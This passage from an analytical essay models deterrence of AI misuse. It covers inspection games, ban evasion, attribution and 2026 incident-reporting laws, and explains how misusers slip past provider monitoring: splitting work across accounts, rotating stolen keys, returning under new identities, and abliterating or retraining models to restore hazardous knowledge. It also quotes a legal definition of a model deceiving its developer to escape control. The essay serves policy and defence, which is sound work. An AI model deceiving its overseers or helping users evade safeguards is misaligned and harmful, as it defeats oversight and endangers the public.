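Splitting a project across accounts makes deterrence much harder. Under the two-flag rule, spreading 50 harmful fragments over 25 accounts instead of one cut the chance of an investigation from 26% to about 1%. To deter a user with a B of 10, the loss would have to rise from about 28 to nearly 1,000, even though each of the 25 accounts is worth less to its owner than a single long-standing one.

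The formula also assumes that a user who gets caught gains nothing. If the user keeps a share k of the benefit, the condition becomes

p > B / ((1 − k) × B + L)

Suppose the benefit B is 10, the penalty L is 1, and the user has already obtained half of the benefit when the provider bans them. The detection probability needed to deter them is then 10/6, or 167%, so even certain detection wouldn't work, because the user would still come out ahead by 4. If L is 90, keeping half the benefit raises the threshold only from 10% to 10.5%. Early detection therefore matters most where penalties are weak.

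So far the provider's behaviour has been fixed. Game theorists study what happens when the inspector also responds to incentives, in what they call inspection games. Suppose a thorough check of one account costs the provider c and always finds misuse, while misuse that it misses costs the provider H. If a share q of the users misuse the model, a check pays only when q × H is greater than c. When misuse is rarer than that, the provider saves money by checking less, and misuse becomes attractive again. In the simplest version of the game, the two sides balance at

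q = c / H

With c at 1 and H at 100, 1% of users misuse the model. Raising H to 1,000 cuts misuse to 0.1%. The users' penalty, L, doesn't appear in this formula, so a harsher penalty doesn't change the rate of misuse, though it lets the provider check less often.

Real providers don't adjust this precisely. Probes and classifiers are cheap enough to run on everything, so the result applies best to human investigation, which is expensive and easy to cut when nothing seems to be happening. There are two possible remedies. A government can raise H by penalising providers for poor monitoring, since a provider's own loss from an attack is probably much smaller than society's. Or the provider can commit to checking at a rate above the deterrence threshold, even when misuse is rare. Users have to believe the commitment, which is another reason to let outsiders verify the monitoring.

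### Why speed matters when banned users return

A ban is a weak penalty if the user can open another account. Suppose the provider takes d days to detect a user, and the user takes r days to get back in. Over a long period, the user has access for this share of the time:

d / (d + r)

These figures are illustrations too.

| Days until detection | Days until return | Share of time with access |
|---|---|---|
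| 20 | 3 | 87% |
| 10 | 3 | 77% |
| 20 | 6 | 77% |
| 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 1 | 30 | 3% |

Only the ratio of the two times matters, so detecting users twice as fast has the same effect as making their return take twice as long. But faster detection usually means acting on less evidence, which leads to more mistakes with existing customers, while slowing re-entry usually means stricter checks on everyone who opens an account.

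In May 2026 Anthropic banned every account it had linked to the chikungunya platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that hid users' locations. The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The researchers who used the platform continued to reach Claude through partner services with zero data retention. If we guess that the operator needs three days to return after each ban, Anthropic would have to detect each new account within a day to limit the operator's access to 25% of the time.

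Anthropic does not say how long it took to detect this operator, but other cases in the same report lasted weeks. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties worked for a month using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own.

Faster detection also gives investigators more chances to identify a user who keeps returning, because each new account is another opportunity to find out who is behind it. Suppose a project needs 30 days of access and the user takes three days to return after each ban. If each account is detected after 20 days, the user finishes in 33 days and is banned once. If each is detected after one day, the project takes 117 days and the user is banned 29 times. But some projects are too short for this to help. The orthopoxvirus grant application took about an hour, so only a block during the conversation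 could have stopped it.

The calculation changes again when the user has spare accounts, as Alibaba did, because r is then close to zero and the user has access almost 100% of the time. It can then be better to wait before banning any accounts. Suppose an attacker uses ten accounts one after another, and the provider can detect each after a day. Banning them one by one gives the attacker ten days of access, while watching for five days to identify all ten and then closing them together gives five. O'Brien, Ee and Williams note that security teams sometimes hold back like this to learn who an attacker is and how to keep them out. The provider should still block or weaken the dangerous answers while it watches.

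### Whom penalties deter

The evidence so far is discouraging even for established companies, which the deterrence condition ought to fit best because they have customers, investors and foreign business to lose. The seven Chinese companies ran their distillation campaigns after Anthropic published its first account of the practice in February 2026, and Alibaba's continued into July although Anthropic had accused it in June. These companies may have expected to gain a great deal, or to lose little from an accusation by an American competitor. Fear for its reputation deters a company only if the people whose opinion matters to it would believe the accusation and care about it.

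Anonymous criminals have even less to fear. One Russian-speaking group described by Anthropic attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. None of them worked, but failing did the group so little harm that it could keep trying. Against attackers like these, preventing access makes more sense than relying on penalties. States are also hard to deter, because a government that orders an espionage campaign can protect its operators from prosecution and replace their accounts at public expense.

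Attribution is a separate problem from detection. A provider may know that an account is misusing a model without knowing who is behind it. Suppose that someone whom the provider identifies loses 90, and someone it doesn't identify loses only an account worth 1. If the provider can identify one in five of the users it detects, the average loss is

0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 1 = 18.8

When B is 10, the chance of detection needed to deter an attempt rises from 10% to 35%. If the provider can identify only one in 20, the required chance rises to 65%.

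The penalty can also hurt the wrong person. Activity on a stolen key is traced to the key's owner. If the provider cancels the key, the owner's products may stop working, while the thief switches to another key. Similarly, banning a reseller's account may not affect its customers. But it does reduce the reseller's profit, and resellers may be easier to deter than their customers because their motive is money. When Anthropic acted against a network of fake dating apps, it also banned accounts that belonged directly to the operator's employees, which are harder to replace than disposable accounts.

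Penalties do not deter accidents, because no one decides to cause them. If a company unknowingly restores hazardous knowledge while fine-tuning a model, a duty to test the fine-tuned model might catch the problem.

It is also hard to tell whether deterrence has worked. Apart from one distillation campaign, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved Fable or Mythos models. Attackers may have feared detection on those models, been blocked by the safeguards, or found older models good enough. Some attackers may also have gone undetected. Counts of banned accounts can't distinguish between these explanations.

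### Reporting duties in late 2026

Incident-reporting laws put pressure on providers instead of users. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the voluntary code of practice gives the details. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act impose similar duties. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version of the New York law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

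The deadlines in the table come from ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) for the EU, from the copy of the Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

| | EU code of practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
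| Urgent cases | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases |

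Under the EU code, companies must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must look for incidents in news coverage, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This matters because a company that expects to be punished for reporting incidents has a reason not to look for them.

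These duties mostly begin after harm has occurred. California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that increases the risk of catastrophe. Under this definition, a provider would not have to report a theft of weights, or a customer restoring a model's knowledge of biological weapons, if nobody had been hurt. The New York bill uses the same four categories. The EU code partly fills this gap, because signatories must update their report on a model when their case for its safety no longer holds.

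Companies can use a wider definition of an incident internally. OpenAI's response plan, for example, covers more kinds of incident than the law requires it to report. Staff first assess and contain the problem, then decide whether any law requires a report. A restored capability could count as an incident under such a plan long before it did under the Californian law.

The American laws may affect monitoring more through the safety frameworks that they require large developers to publish and follow. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill for the final version, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include failing to report an incident or to comply with its own framework. If a company promises to retest a model after every change and doesn't, the state can fine it even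 though no law required the test. However, a company can protect itself by promising less. For example, OpenAI's statement about lighter tests is worded so loosely that it would be almost impossible to violate.

These rules apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a fine of $1 million or even $3 million is small for them and hardly raises H in the inspection game. Public embarrassment might raise it more, but both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymous summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. This confidentiality should make companies more willing to report incidents, but it should also remove some of the pressure on them to prevent the next one.

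### People who modify models

Someone who modifies another company's model may face none of these duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model, and it expects few current modifications to reach that threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

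According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a person who crosses the line by modifying a model in the most advanced category takes on all of that category's duties, including notifying the Commission.

Cheap relearning falls far below the threshold. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original training compute, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives the substitute for the most advanced models as a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Suppose someone trains a model with 400 billion weights on 300 million tokens of hazardous text, the amount that the *Deep Ignorance* researchers used on their much smaller filtered models. At six operations per weight for each token, that takes

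6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 7 × 10²⁰ operations

The person could repeat the run about 4,600 times before reaching the threshold. Undoing unlearning takes even less computing, and so does abliteration.

However, the one-third figure is only an indication. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the significant change itself as the core test. The Commission could therefore argue that restoring a model's knowledge of biological weapons is a significant change in capability or systemic risk, however little computing it took. This legal route is unreliable, though. A modifier who stays far below the threshold will probably assume that no duties apply, and nobody will know whether that is wrong until a regulator takes up a case.

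The American laws also set their threshold by computing power, covering developers who have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, but someone who downloads another company's model and fine-tunes it for a few hours uses far less than that, so the laws probably don't cover that person.

The original developer's obligations are less clear when someone else's altered version of its model causes harm. In December 2025 New York's governor announced terms that would let a developer reporting such an incident describe the limits of its knowledge, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The reporting section now in the state's code doesn't contain that provision. The January bill does allow a large developer to argue that another person was responsible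 for the harm, though for an open-weight model that person may be an anonymous uploader whom nobody can find.

A trigger based on what a modification does would fit reacquisition better than one based on computing power. For example, a law could require anyone who publishes or sells an altered version of a highly capable model to test it for dangerous capabilities and lost refusals. But many modifiers are hobbyists who couldn't run such tests, and the ones who most need watching would ignore the law. Model libraries and cloud companies are easier to find and have more to lose, so a requirement that they test altered versions of the most capable models would be easier to enforce.
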